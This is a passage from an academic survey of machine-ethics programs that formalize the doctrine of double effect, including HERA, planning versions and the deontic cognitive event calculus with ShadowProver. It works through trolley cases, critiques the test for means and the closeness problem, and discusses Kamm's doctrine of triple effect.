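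| What happens | *p* before the event | *h* before the event | Goal reached? | *h* at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent carries out the plan | True | True | Yes | True |
| The agent acts, but one deletes *h* from the action's effects | True | False | No | True |
| The agent does nothing | False | False | Yes | True |

The do-no-harm rule compares the first row with the last. The harm is present at the end whether or not the agent acts, so the agent could not have avoided it and the plan passes. The rule against instrumental harm compares the first row with the second. Without *h*, the action would not have achieved the goal, so *h* is a means to the goal. The plan therefore fails this rule, and with it the doctrine of double effect.

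The two rules give different results because they remove different things. The agent could have left out the whole action, but it could not have performed the action with only one of its effects, as the second row supposes. Tests for means generally rely on such impossible options. QUALM's test, for instance, uses a case in which the terror bomber's bombs hit their target without killing anyone. In most examples this isolates what the harm contributes, but here it leads the rule to forbid a plan that leaves the world no worse than doing nothing would.

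HERA and the planning version also treat unavoidable harm differently. In the boat case, HERA does not count the biggest person's death because he would have died anyway, and a harm that the act did not cause cannot violate any of the five conditions. The rule for plans counts every harm in the final state, including those the agent could not have prevented.

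## The deontic cognitive event calculus, 2017 to 2021

HERA stores an agent's intentions as a list, and the planning version replaces the list with a goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, wanted a program to reason about intentions together with beliefs, knowledge and obligations, so they used a richer logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus. "Deontic" means concerned with obligation.

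### The knife owner

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argued that ordinary first-order logic, the standard logic of objects, properties and words like "every" and "some", goes wrong when it has to represent states of mind. In their example, an agent knows that the killer is whoever owns a certain knife. Moe owns the knife, but the agent does not know that Moe is the killer. Suppose a programmer writes "knows" as an ordinary predicate `K`:

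1. `K(a, Killer(owner(knife)))`: agent *a* knows that the knife's owner is the killer.
2. `¬K(a, Killer(Moe))`: *a* does not know that Moe is the killer.
3. `Moe = owner(knife)`: Moe is the knife's owner.
4. `K(a, Killer(Moe))`: this follows from lines 1 and 3.

The first three lines can all be true, but line 4 contradicts line 2. This happens because first-order logic always lets one swap two names for the same thing, even though a person can know something about Moe under one description and not under another.

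Intentions also depend on how their object is described. A soldier may intend to shoot the sniper on the roof without intending to shoot his own brother, even if the sniper is his brother. A program that replaced "the sniper" with "his brother" would attribute to the soldier an intention he does not have, and the doctrine of double effect might then forbid the shot for the wrong reason.

The earlier logic programs do not produce this contradiction, because they have no predicate like `K` and so cannot express such statements.

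### The operators and the prover

The calculus keeps the event calculus for describing what happens and adds operators for states of mind and obligations:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `K(a, t, φ)` | Agent *a* knows at time *t* that φ. |
| `B(a, t, φ)` | *a* believes at *t* that φ. |
| `D(a, t, φ)` | *a* desires at *t* that φ. |
| `I(a, t, φ)` | *a* intends at *t* that φ. |
| `O(a, t, φ, χ)` | If φ holds, *a* ought at *t* to see to it that χ. |

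The calculus also has operators for perception, communication and common knowledge. Because φ can itself contain operators, a programmer can write that one agent knows what another intends.

Rules of inference give the operators their meaning. An agent knows what it perceives and believes what it knows, and whatever it knows is true. It also believes everything that follows from its beliefs. People do not reason this thoroughly, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord thought the rule suited more deliberate agents, such as organizations. They gave no such rule for intentions, and double effect depends on its absence. An agent who intends to turn the trolley, and believes that the man will die as a result, does not thereby intend his death.

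To find proofs, they wrote a program called ShadowProver. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, described its method for a small part of the calculus:

1. Replace every statement that begins with an operator by a single symbol, its "shadow".
2. Give the result to an ordinary first-order prover.
3. If that prover fails, use the rules for the operators to derive new statements, and start again.

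In the knife example, line 1 becomes a symbol such as *p* and line 4 becomes *q*. The first-order prover still has the fact that Moe owns the knife, but *p* contains no name to replace, so the prover cannot derive *q*.

A simpler method would treat the operators as predicates, which is fast but leads to the contradiction above. Another would write all the rules of the calculus in first-order logic, which is accurate but can be very slow. In 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues had not yet proved that their algorithm derives every valid conclusion and no invalid ones. No prover can settle every question in first-order logic, so ShadowProver may also need a time limit.

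### The conditions F1 to F4

The formal version of the doctrine applies to an act α an agent *a* performs at time *t* in situation σ. The set Γ contains the background formulas, which cover the physics of the case and what the agent knows and believes. The function μ gives each fluent a utility at each moment, positive for a good fluent and negative for a bad one. The program looks ahead to a time horizon *H*. In the table, *S* is the set of fluents the act starts, *E* is the set it ends, *g* is a good fluent and *b* is a bad one.

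| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | `Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))` | The act is not forbidden. |
| F2 | `Γ ⊢ Σ(y from t+1 to H) [Σ(f in S) μ(f, y) − Σ(f in E) μ(f, y)] > γ` | The net utility exceeds a positive threshold γ. |
| F3a | `Γ ⊢ ∃g∈S I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) ∨ ∃b∈E I(a, t, ¬Holds(b, y))`, for some *y* after *t* and up to *H* | The agent intends at least one good effect. |
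| F3b | `Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y))` for every *b* in *S*, and `Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬Holds(g, y))` for every *g* in *E*, at every such *y* | The agent intends no bad effect. |
| F4 | `Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t1), Holds(g, t2))`, for every *b* that holds at *t1* and *g* that holds at *t2* | No bad effect is a means to a good one. |

The symbol ⊢ means that the formulas on its left prove the one on its right, and ⊬ means that they do not. The operator ▷ stands for "is a means to".

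The table corrects F1, which has an extra negation before `O` in the paper. With that negation, an act would meet the condition as long as nobody could prove that it was allowed, so a plainly forbidden act would pass.

Even after the correction, the use of ⊬ favors the agent. The program treats an act as allowed if it finds no proof of a prohibition, and it treats a bad effect as unintended if it finds no proof that the agent intends it. A gap in Γ, or a prover that runs out of time, can therefore let an act pass F1 and F3b. The same failures can make an act fail F3a, because there the program must prove that the agent intends something good.

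Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also stated a requirement for F3a in words but left it out of the formula. F2 must still hold when the intended good effect is the only good effect counted. This rule, which HERA lacks, would stop an agent from intending a trivial benefit and relying on a large accidental one to justify the harm.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that a longer horizon *H* makes the doctrine stronger. This is true of F3b and F4, which then apply to more moments, but an act that fails F2 over a short horizon can satisfy it over a longer one if a benefit arrives late. They also proposed stronger versions that require every act of an agent to comply at all times, or in all situations. The calculus cannot yet express the version for all situations, because it does not allow quantification over formulas.

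### Removing the people involved in a harm

The definition of ▷ differs from the tests in QUALM and HERA, which remove a harm and leave the person in place. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord instead remove every person and thing that the description of the harm mentions:

1. Collect the names in the harmful fluent. For `dead(P3)` there is only one, `P3`. For a fluent such as `married(jack, sister(mary))` they are `jack`, `mary` and `sister(mary)`.
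2. Delete every formula in Γ that contains any of these names.
3. Check whether the good effect still follows. If it does, the harm is a side effect, and otherwise it is a means.

In the paper's notation, ⊙(*f*) is the set of names in a fluent *f*, and ⊗(Γ, θ) is the set of formulas in Γ that contain no name in θ. The printed definition makes *f* a means to a later fluent *g* if both hold and

`Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t2)`

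This formula keeps the wrong set. Since ⊗(Γ, ⊙(*f*)) already describes the world without the people and things involved in *f*, subtracting it from Γ leaves only the formulas that do mention them. The explanation beside the formula describes removing those formulas, so the intended condition must be

`⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t2)`

Three similar definitions cover harms and benefits that consist in a fluent not holding. The trolley cases need one of these because the benefit is that certain people are not dead.

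In Footbridge, the harm is `dead(P3)` and the act is `push(P3, track1, 3)`, which puts P3 at position 3 on the main track. Deleting every formula that mentions P3 also deletes the push. The trolley then kills the people on the track, so P3's death is a means. In Switch, the act is `switch(trolley, track1, track2)`, which does not mention P3, so the deletion leaves it in place. The trolley still leaves the main track, so P3's death is a side effect.

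This resembles Thomson's test, in which the one person goes out of existence before the agent acts. An advantage is that the man's body and his death are both removed, so it no longer matters whether the programmer linked the body or the death to the rescue.

However, the result now depends on which names appear in which formulas. If a programmer describes the same harm in Switch as `crushed(P3, track2)` instead of `dead(P3)`, the program must delete everything that mentions the side track, including the act of switching the trolley onto it. Without that act, the trolley kills the people on the main track, so the program classifies the harm as a means and forbids switching the trolley.

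The test also fails when the same person suffers the harm and receives the benefit. If a drug cures a patient but makes her hair fall out, the hair loss is clearly a side effect. But deleting every formula about the patient also deletes the cure, so the program would count the hair loss as a means to the cure. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord noticed a version of this problem. If the event is hitting a window with a bat, removing everything involved also removes the window, so the window cannot break. They called the definition "far from perfect" but good enough for a first attempt.

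The basic definition assumes that each thing has only one name, but in the knife example Moe has two, his own and "the owner of the knife". For such cases they supplied a second definition, which also deletes formulas containing any other name that provably refers to the same thing.

### The two simulations

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the conditions on Switch and Footbridge, with two people on the main track instead of five. P1 stands at position 4 and P2 at position 5. In Switch, the agent can divert the trolley from position 3 onto a side track, where P3 stands at position 3. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5. The background formulas include an obligation to save P1 and P2, from which the program derives the agent's intention to save them.

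| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate the case without the act | 0.591 seconds | 0.602 seconds |
| Time to simulate the case with the act | 1.116 seconds | 0.801 seconds |
| Result for F4 | Holds | Fails |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 seconds | 0.055 seconds |

ShadowProver took another 0.57 seconds to confirm F1, F3a and F3b for both cases together. F2 also held in both, so the cases differ only on F4.

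These results require a looser reading of F2 and F3a than the printed formulas allow. The formulas cover only fluents that the act starts or ends, but P1 and P2 are alive throughout, so the act prevents their deaths rather than ending them. The published definition of a direct consequence in HERA has the same gap.

The simulations also make little use of the operators that motivated the calculus. Nothing in Γ forbids pushing people, and in both cases the agent intends only to save P1 and P2, so F1 and F3 give the same results for both acts. F4 does not refer to intentions. Checking it requires only deleting formulas and working out where the trolley goes, which the event calculus could have done alone. The operators would matter for the pilot who hates the families beside the factory, but a trolley problem with a well-meaning agent does not test them.

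### Building an agent or checking one

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed that an engineer could either build a new agent that reasons with the conditions or add them as a separate layer to an existing system, such as a planner or neural network. The layer would check the system much as software verifiers check other programs.

Such a check requires a system to reveal more than its behavior. In their example, two self-driving cars have the same utilities and available actions, and each must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill them when it can, so only its action violates the doctrine.

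They therefore required that the checker be able to establish two things about a system at any time:

- what the system intends
- which acts its rules prohibit

They called this the gray box requirement. A black box, which reveals only its inputs and outputs, cannot meet it. The system could report its intentions in words, but the checker would then have to trust the report. A white box, whose internal states are fully open, can be checked, at least in theory. The two disclosures are not sufficient, because F2 and F4 also require a utility function and a model of each act's effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord took the utility function as given.

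They sketched how two common kinds of system might meet the requirement. One is a planner in the style of STRIPS, in which each action has preconditions and a list of facts it adds or deletes. The planner's goal serves as the intention, and a programmer can add a ranking of actions from forbidden to obligatory. They suggested a simpler definition of means than entity removal. An effect *e1* is a means to *e2* if *e1* is a precondition of one action in the plan and a later action adds *e2*.

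This definition can miss harms that are means to the goal and count harms that are not. Suppose a terror bomber's plan has two actions, bombing the school and then demanding surrender. The demand has `civilians_killed` as a precondition and adds `war_over`. The deaths are a means to ending the war, but the definition misses them because the action that requires them is the one that ends the war, not an earlier one. Suppose instead that a strategic bomber destroys a munitions plant, sends medical aid to the victims and then accepts the enemy's surrender. If sending aid has civilian casualties as a precondition, the definition counts the casualties as a means to the surrender, even though the aid did not contribute to it. Lindner and colleagues' method of deleting effects and rerunning the plan handles both examples correctly.

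The other sketch concerns partially observable Markov decision processes, in which an agent that cannot see the full state of the world chooses actions to maximize a reward. Such an agent has no goal except reward, and its states have no parts to classify as good or bad. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggested dividing each state into variables with separate utilities and naming certain states as goals, so that the agent has something to intend. They did not explain how to identify means in this model. The conditions also could not handle uncertainty, though the group published an uncertainty system for this family of logics, *Strength Factors* (2017), in the same year.

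### The reluctant agent

The 2017 paper's informal version of the doctrine adds a condition, C5, that the other programs lack. If an act has bad effects, the agent must wish that the situation were different and that it did not have to act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord took the idea from the philosopher Haig Khatchadourian. They thought it captured how people normally use the doctrine, which is for dilemmas they would prefer not to face. But they left it out of the formal version because it depends on what the agent would do in other circumstances.

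Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2018), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, then formalized it in two parts:

- **C5a.** The agent wants to be in a different situation, in which it has at least one option that is not forbidden and has no bad effects.
- **C5b.** The agent believes that in such a situation it would not perform the act.

C5b requires a logic for statements of the form "if φ had been true, ψ would have been true". The ordinary "if" of logic does not work here because it makes every such statement true whenever φ is false. Under Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's rule, such a statement follows from Γ if some part of Γ is consistent with φ and, together with φ, proves ψ. It also follows if φ contradicts itself.

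This rule is very permissive, as one of their own test problems shows. Γ contains two statements, that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. The program proves that if Socrates had not been mortal, he would not have been human, by keeping the first and dropping the second. But the rule also allows dropping the first and keeping the second, which proves that he would still have been human. The rule gives no reason to prefer either answer. For the same reason, C5b could hold for an agent even if the rule also proved that the agent would perform the act anyway.

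The program derived C5a in about 0.78 seconds and C5b in 8.378 seconds for the trolley dilemmas. Its premises were a description of the situations and a general assumption that agents should do only what is not forbidden and will choose an act with only good effects when they can. An agent that meets this assumption is reluctant by definition. A better test would include an agent like the car that enjoys killing dogs, to see whether the condition rules it out.

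Counterfactuals were also slow to check. On 16 small problems of 2 to 15 premises, the program took an average of 2.5 seconds to prove a true counterfactual and 19.7 seconds to deal with an absurd one. In the worst case it has to search every subset of Γ. It also has to check that each subset is consistent with φ, by looking for a contradiction until a time limit expires.

### Self-sacrifice

Under the ordinary doctrine, a person may not jump in front of the trolley to save the people on the track, because the jumper's own death would be a means to the rescue. Most people would admire the act, so the group added an exception. In Govindarajulu and colleagues' 2019 version, an agent may use a bad effect as a means if it knows that the bad effects are confined to itself. They also tied two other conditions to the agent's beliefs, so that the agent must believe that the act is not forbidden and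 that its net utility exceeds the threshold.

The exception for self-sacrifice requires a robot to know that it will itself be destroyed. Philosophers call this *de se* knowledge. A robot might know that unit 7 will be destroyed without knowing that it is unit 7. Govindarajulu and colleagues described their prover for a fragment of the calculus that does not yet cover such knowledge.

The exception also fixes a fault in the test for means. Suppose a rescuer burns her hand while opening a door to let people out of a fire. The burn is a side effect, but the program tests it by deleting every formula that mentions the rescuer, including the one in which she opens the door. With that formula deleted, nobody escapes, so the burn counts as a means, and F4 would forbid the rescue if there were no exception. If the hot door also burned a bystander who helped her open it, the exception would not apply,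 because the harm would no longer be confined to the rescuer.

### Guns that check their users

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, applied the doctrine to human acts. They imagined an AI system that guards a gun and locks it unless firing would be ethically permissible. They ran two simple simulations:

| | What happens | What the program proves | Time on a laptop |
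|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation 1 | A gunman tries to shoot innocent people | Firing is forbidden, and double effect does not override this, so the gun must lock | Under 1 second |
| Simulation 2 | Police try to shoot the gunman, which would save four officers | Double effect permits the shot, so the gun must not lock | 3 seconds |

To derive the prohibition in the first simulation, the program needs a reason why killing is wrong. Bringsjord and colleagues used the idea that killing people prevents them from achieving any of their future goals. By their definition, *x* prevents *y* from achieving a goal if *x* knows that *y* has the goal, knows how *y* intends to pursue it, knows that a certain act would block it, and performs that act. This definition fits a mass shooting poorly, because a gunman who fires at strangers usually knows nothing about their goals or plans. The program can forbid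 the shooting only if someone enters as a fact that the gunman has this knowledge.

The second simulation is close to Aquinas's case of self-defence, in which the defender can seem to use harm as a means. Entity removal tests this by deleting every formula that mentions the gunman. The threat then disappears and the officers survive, so his death is not a means to saving them.

The same reasoning would apply to innocent people who are merely in the way. In Foot's story of the cavers trapped behind a fat man, removing him from the model clears the exit and the others escape, so the test would classify his death as a side effect of blowing him up. A program could forbid the explosion only through some other condition, such as a rule under F1 against killing the innocent.

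Bringsjord and colleagues held that a gun can apply the doctrine only if its AI can find out what the user intends and whether the act is forbidden. This applies the gray box requirement to a person. The 2017 paper held that a black box cannot be checked, and people do not disclose their intentions in a form that a program can read. If the AI has no evidence about an officer's motives, F3b counts in the officer's favor, even if he fires out of the private hatred that Aquinas condemned.

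Although the group had formalized C5 by then, the 2021 paper again left it for future work. Other papers by the group addressed different gaps. The Rensselaer AI and Reasoning Lab's publication list (RAIR Lab, 2022) includes a 2018 paper on automating the doctrine of triple effect, a doctrine the 2017 paper had already claimed to cover, and papers from 2020 and 2022 on ethical decisions under uncertainty. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) considered an agent that must solve an ethical problem using what other agents tell it. The agent must decide which reports to accept before it can apply any of the conditions.

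## What counts as a means: the closeness problem and the loop case

In Footbridge, the agent needs the man's body in front of the trolley but not his death. A program that forbids the push because the death is a means must therefore link the death to the use of his body. Usually the programmer writes this link into the description of the case, before the program starts reasoning.

### Attempts to define closeness

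*Plans and their Accomplishment* gives the example of a gunman who follows orders to sneak into a zoo at night and kill the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. At his trial, he argues that he intended only to kill a mammal, since it made no difference to him that this one was human. An agent can understate what it intended either by leaving out the harm, as when it claims to want the collision but not the death, or by describing the victim more generally, as a mammal or a heavy object.

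Stuchlik (2021) explains in *The Closeness Problem* that if intentions are this fine-grained, an agent hardly ever has to intend harm. The doctrine then fails to forbid many plainly objectionable acts, unless it includes a criterion for which effects are too close to harm to count as incidental.

Such a criterion is hard to find because it must not count too many harms as intended. Some defenders of the doctrine forbid an abortion that would save the mother's life but allow a doctor to remove the cancerous womb of a pregnant woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is hard to see how these cases differ, since the death of the fetus seems to be a side effect in both or, on a broader criterion, intended in both.

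Jonathan Bennett, who devised the case of a terror bomber who needs his victims only to look dead, thought the closeness problem was fatal. FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of “Closeness”*, reports the charge that the distinction between intended and foreseen harm is arbitrary, so that anyone who uses it to excuse one harmful act could equally use it to excuse others. Bennett considered several criteria of closeness and rejected them. One, for instance, holds that real death is too close to apparent death because no bomber could produce one without the other. But the strategic bomber cannot destroy the munitions plant without killing the children nearby, so this criterion would condemn him as well.

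FitzPatrick's own answer is to distinguish causing a harm from constituting it. Being blown to pieces constitutes a man's death rather than causing some later event that kills him, so Foot's cavers cannot intend to blow him to pieces without intending his death. But the strategic bomber can intend to destroy the plant without intending the deaths, because the explosion only causes them.

This deals with the cavers but not clearly with Footbridge, where the collision causes the man's death, perhaps hours later in a hospital. One could reply that being hit by a trolley is already a serious injury. The doctrine would then have to forbid injury as a means, with an exception for surgeons who amputate a limb to save a life.

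Warren Quinn tried to avoid the question by changing what the doctrine restricts. He asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that harms them, in order to further his purpose through their involvement. Quinn called this direct agency. Pushing the man counts as direct agency whether or not the agent intends his death, because the agent intends him to be in the trolley's path. Quinn held that direct agency can be justified, but only by a greater benefit than would justify an equally harmful side effect.

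The change makes other cases harder to explain. The doctrine's defenders usually say that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to shield his comrades and only foresees his own death. Shelly Kagan objected that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended the harm. The soldier who jumps involves himself in the same way. If his act and killing in self-defence are both permissible direct agency, the difference between means and side effects cannot be what makes them permissible.

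The closeness problem may also return in a new form. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp raised it against Quinn in *Quinn on Double Effect* and went back to Foot's request for a criterion. One way to raise it is to adapt the gunman's defence. A man who pushes somebody off a footbridge could say that he meant to involve a heavy object, and that its being a person did not matter to his plan.

Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reviewed the proposed solutions in *So Close, Yet So Far* (2015) and concluded that the problem is probably intractable. They also questioned the idea behind the doctrine, that people should not aim at evil. If "evil" means something wrong, the explanation is circular, since the act would be wrong because the agent aims at something wrong. If it means only something bad for somebody, aiming at it is not always wrong, as the surgeon example shows. They preferred a principle like Quinn's,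 which does not depend on whether the agent intends harm, although it also faces Kagan's objection. *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017) replies to them, and the more recent *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* combines two versions of the objection into a dilemma, which it presents as unsolved.

Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, gave up on a metaphysical theory of closeness and argued instead that our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing something determines what an agent intends. Everybody knows that blowing a man up is killing him, even if the cavers deny it. This view may well be right, but a program has no such understanding unless somebody encodes it.

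### How the programs settle the question

ACORDA's label for intentional killing, `i_kill`, does roughly what Chappell's view would require. In the Footbridge program, Pereira and Saptawijaya derived the death and the stopping of the trolley separately, so a but-for test on those rules would classify the death as a side effect. ACORDA forbids the push only because of the label.

People's moral judgments affect when they apply such a label. Experiments by Joshua Knobe found that we are more likely to say that somebody brought about a result intentionally if we disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Someone might say that this agent intended the workman's death, yet deny that a bystander who turns the trolley to save five people intends the death of the one, even though the causal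 structure is the same in both cases. A programmer who already thinks an act is wrong may therefore be quicker to write `i_kill`.

In the 2015 program by Berreby and colleagues, the crash into the man breaks the rule on means because this single event both kills him, which makes it undesirable, and stops the train, which prevents the crash into the five.

Suppose a programmer splits this event into a collision and a death:

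| Event | What it requires | What it brings about |
|---|---|---|
| `crash(G, B)`, as published | The train and group *G* are on section *B* | *G* is no longer alive, and the train is no longer on *B* |
| `collide(G, B)` | The train and group *G* are on section *B* | *G* has been struck, and the train is no longer on *B* |
| `die(G)` | *G* has been struck | *G* is no longer alive |

The story is the same, except that the man dies a moment after the train hits him. The collision prevents the five deaths, but it is not undesirable. The program classifies an event as undesirable only if it ends a right, and the only right at stake is life. The man's death is undesirable, but it prevents nothing, because the train has already stopped. No single event is undesirable and also prevents the five deaths, so the means test no longer forbids the push.

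No other condition rules out the push either. Pushing the man only moves him, so the act is not wrong in itself, and one death does not outweigh five. The program would now permit the push as well as the switch.

Berreby and colleagues mention a right to safety. A programmer could restore the original verdict by adding this right to the program and specifying that the collision ends it. This resembles Mikhail's solution, which treats the collision as a battery. But the program would then, like HERA, forbid Winfield's robot to save a person by bumping into her.

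The planning version by Lindner and colleagues uses a single fact in place of a single event. The push has the effect that the man is dead on the track, and this stops the trolley. Deleting that effect means the man is neither dead nor in the way, so the five die. If a programmer replaces it with two facts, `on_track` and `dead`, deleting the death leaves the body on the track, where it still stops the trolley, and the push passes the test for means. The push still fails the doctrine as a whole, but only because the programmer also gave the act of pushing a negative utility.

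Distinguishing between the man's death and his body does not change the result of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test, because the test removes the man himself. The test is closer to Quinn's idea than to the traditional doctrine because it checks whether the rescue depends on the victim's presence. But Quinn's direct agency also includes getting rid of someone who is in the way, as Foot's cavers do, and the test does not detect such cases.

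| Program | What ties the death to the rescue in Footbridge | Result of the means test if the death and the blocking body are separate |
|---|---|---|
| ACORDA | A label for killings in which a human stops the trolley | Forbidden; they are already separate |
| Berreby and colleagues (2015) | One event that kills the man and stops the train | Permitted |
| Planning version | One fact, that the man is dead on the track | Permitted |
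| QUALM and HERA | The programmer's choice of which effects count as harms | Permitted if only the death counts, forbidden if the collision does |
| Deontic cognitive event calculus | Removal of the man together with his death | Forbidden |

### The heaviest man in the boat

Lindner and colleagues conceded that throwing the biggest person out of the overloaded boat seems to violate HERA's condition on means. They still permitted it, reasoning that he would have drowned anyway.

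That is true in their model, but the verdict does not depend on it. With the variables renamed, the equations are:

- `boat_sinks := not throw`
- `big_man_dies := throw or boat_sinks`
- `others_die := boat_sinks`

The condition on means concerns the link between the man's death and the others' survival. If we set `big_man_dies` to false and leave `throw` true, the boat still floats and the others still live. Their survival depends on his being out of the boat, not on his death.

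HERA would therefore permit the throw even if it killed a man who would otherwise have lived. Suppose he alone could survive the sinking by clinging to the wreckage, but will drown if the crew throws him overboard. The second equation becomes `big_man_dies := throw`, which makes the throw a but-for cause of his death. The death counts for −1 and the three survivors for +3, so the total is 2. The death is still not a means, and the throw meets all five conditions.

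The crew's defence, that they never wanted the man dead, only out of the boat, is the one Foot ridiculed. HERA permits the throw because the model has no variable for his being in the sea. If a programmer adds `in_sea := throw`, makes the boat sink unless he is in the sea, and gives `in_sea` a utility of −1, then his being in the sea is a bad consequence that saves the others, and HERA forbids the throw. It is reasonable to ask whether being thrown into the open sea is a harm apart from drowning, but the programmer has to answer that before HERA can check anything.

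### Kamm's defence of turning the trolley in Loop

If the collision counts as a harm, the doctrine forbids the push in Footbridge, which is the usual verdict, but it also forbids turning the trolley in Loop. Frances Kamm wanted to permit the turn without permitting the push. Her doctrine of triple effect distinguishes acting in order to bring about an effect from acting because the effect will occur.

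*The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) sets out Kamm's argument, which starts with the example of a party. The hosts want to have fun, but they would not give the party if they had to clean up alone. They expect their friends to feel indebted and help. So they give the party because their friends will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

Kamm saw Loop the same way. The five face a trolley coming from the front. Turning it removes that threat but creates a new one, since the trolley will now come round the loop towards them from the other side. The man's body removes the new threat by stopping the trolley. On this account, the agent turns the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him.

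The agent would not turn the trolley if the man were not there, but Kamm denied that this shows he intends to hit the man. In the party case, the hosts would not give the party unless their friends would feel indebted, yet they do not intend the indebtedness. If she is right, the but-for tests in QUALM and HERA can show that an agent's plan relies on a harm, but not that the agent intends it. When Berreby and colleagues merged the conditions on means and intention, they assumed that an agent intends any harm its plan relies on.

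Kamm relied instead on three signs of intention that she took from Michael Bratman:

- **Looking for means.** People who intend something look for ways to bring it about. The agent in Loop does not look for ways to hit the man, but only notices that turning the trolley will do so.
- **Persistence.** If one way fails, they try another. Suppose the trolley were about to jump over the man and continue round the loop, unless the agent gave it an extra push. An agent who did not intend to hit him need not be willing to give that push.
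- **Consistency.** They do not adopt plans that conflict with what they intend. The agent in Loop could turn the trolley and then try to get the man out of the way.

Liao doubted that the agent's goal could be as narrow as Kamm's account requires. A trolley from behind would kill the five just as surely as one from the front, and might reach them sooner. The agent's goal must therefore be that the trolley not hit them at all, which makes hitting the man a means to that goal. The party case is different because a host can plausibly want to have fun without wanting the guests to feel indebted.

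He also argued that clear cases of intentional killing can lack two of the three signs. In his example, a guest's mortal enemy asks him to pass a tray of nuts. The guest happens to notice that the tray contains nuts to which the enemy, without knowing it, is deathly allergic, and he passes it. The guest intends to kill his enemy, even though he did not look for a way to do so and would not try another if the enemy decided not to eat.

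Liao's last objection was that the distinction may not matter morally even where we can draw it. Suppose we invite a rich friend to an expensive restaurant because we expect him to insist on paying. Our aim is a pleasant evening, and we may resolve to pay if he does not offer, but we are still taking advantage of him. Likewise, an agent who turns the trolley only because it will hit the man takes advantage of his being on the track, and the man gains nothing from it.

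Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, also examined whether Kamm's distinction could reconcile turning the trolley in Loop with a ban on harm as a means, and was not persuaded. Pereira and Saptawijaya nevertheless cite Otsuka as observing that most moral philosophers find doing so permissible, the judgment Kamm wanted to explain.

Liao noted that Quinn's version could permit the turn in another way. If direct agency only needs a greater benefit to justify it, saving five lives might be enough in Loop. But Footbridge involves the same number of lives, so a rule that only gives more weight to harms used as means cannot permit one act and forbid the other.

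### Programming triple effect

*Reducing Triple Effect to Double Effect* (Pruss 2020) states Kamm's principle for an act with a good effect that the agent intends and an evil effect that he foresees. The evil leads to a further good, which he does not intend but which is one of his reasons for acting. A program applying the principle would need to represent effects that are reasons for acting but are not intended. The programs described so far can record some of what an agent intends and foresees, but none has a category for such effects.

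Pereira and Saptawijaya used a different distinction. They wrote a version of Loop in which either a man is already standing on the side track or the track is empty. If it is empty, the agent can throw the switch and then shove a man onto the track. The main rules are:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `end(save_men, standing_hitting) <- man_stand_sidetrack, turn_side` | If the man is already there and the trolley turns, the five survive because it hits him. |
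| `expect(shoving) <- empty_sidetrack, consider(throwing_switch)` | If the track is empty and the agent throws the switch, he can also shove a man onto it. |
| `end(save_men, placing_hitting) <- place_man_sidetrack, turn_side` | If he does so, the five survive because the trolley hits the man he placed there. |
| `intentional_killing <- end(save_men, placing_hitting)` | Only this last outcome counts as an intentional killing. |

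ACORDA discards the scenario with the shove. In the published results, the agent throws the switch if the man is already on the track and watches if the track is empty. The printed ranking rules do not account for this choice, because they compare five deaths only with outcomes labeled `ni_kill`, and this program has none. Under those rules, ACORDA would also have kept watching as an option when the man is already on the track.

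Pereira and Saptawijaya justified the two labels by how ACORDA arrives at each outcome. When the man is already on the track, the program only has to inspect the scenario to find that he blocks the trolley. When the track is empty, it must assume a further action to put him there. They considered an effect intentional if it required such an action.

A program can carry out this test, but it is closer to a check on who put the man on the track than on why the agent acts. Liao's guest would pass it, because the allergy, the nuts and the request are all in place before he acts, and he takes no further step to make the nuts deadly.

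The new rule also does not cover Footbridge, although Pereira and Saptawijaya say triple effect forbids the push. Their Footbridge program labels the push's outcome `i_kill(1)`, but the triple effect rule checks only for `placing_hitting`. If a programmer replaced the old definition of intentional killing with the new one and changed nothing else, the constraint would permit the push.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claimed in 2017 that their version of double effect subsumes triple effect through its condition on means. They also claimed the first computational simulations of double effect, but they did not simulate Loop, which can test the claim about triple effect. The harm in Loop is P3's death. If we delete every formula that mentions P3, the act of switching the trolley remains, but the trolley now runs round the loop and kills P1 and P2. P3's death therefore counts as a means, and F4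 forbids the act that triple effect permits.

The claim is true in a weaker sense. Any act that satisfies all their conditions involves no provably intended harm, so triple effect should permit it too. But triple effect is meant to permit some acts that double effect forbids, and their conditions cannot do this.

Dropping F4 would not solve the problem. Turning the trolley in Loop could then pass, because nothing in the background formulas proves that the agent intends P3's death. But the push in Footbridge would also pass, since F4 was the only condition it failed in their simulation. To separate the cases, someone would have to encode an intention to hit P3 in Footbridge but not in Loop, and Kamm's critics deny that the agents' intentions differ in this way.

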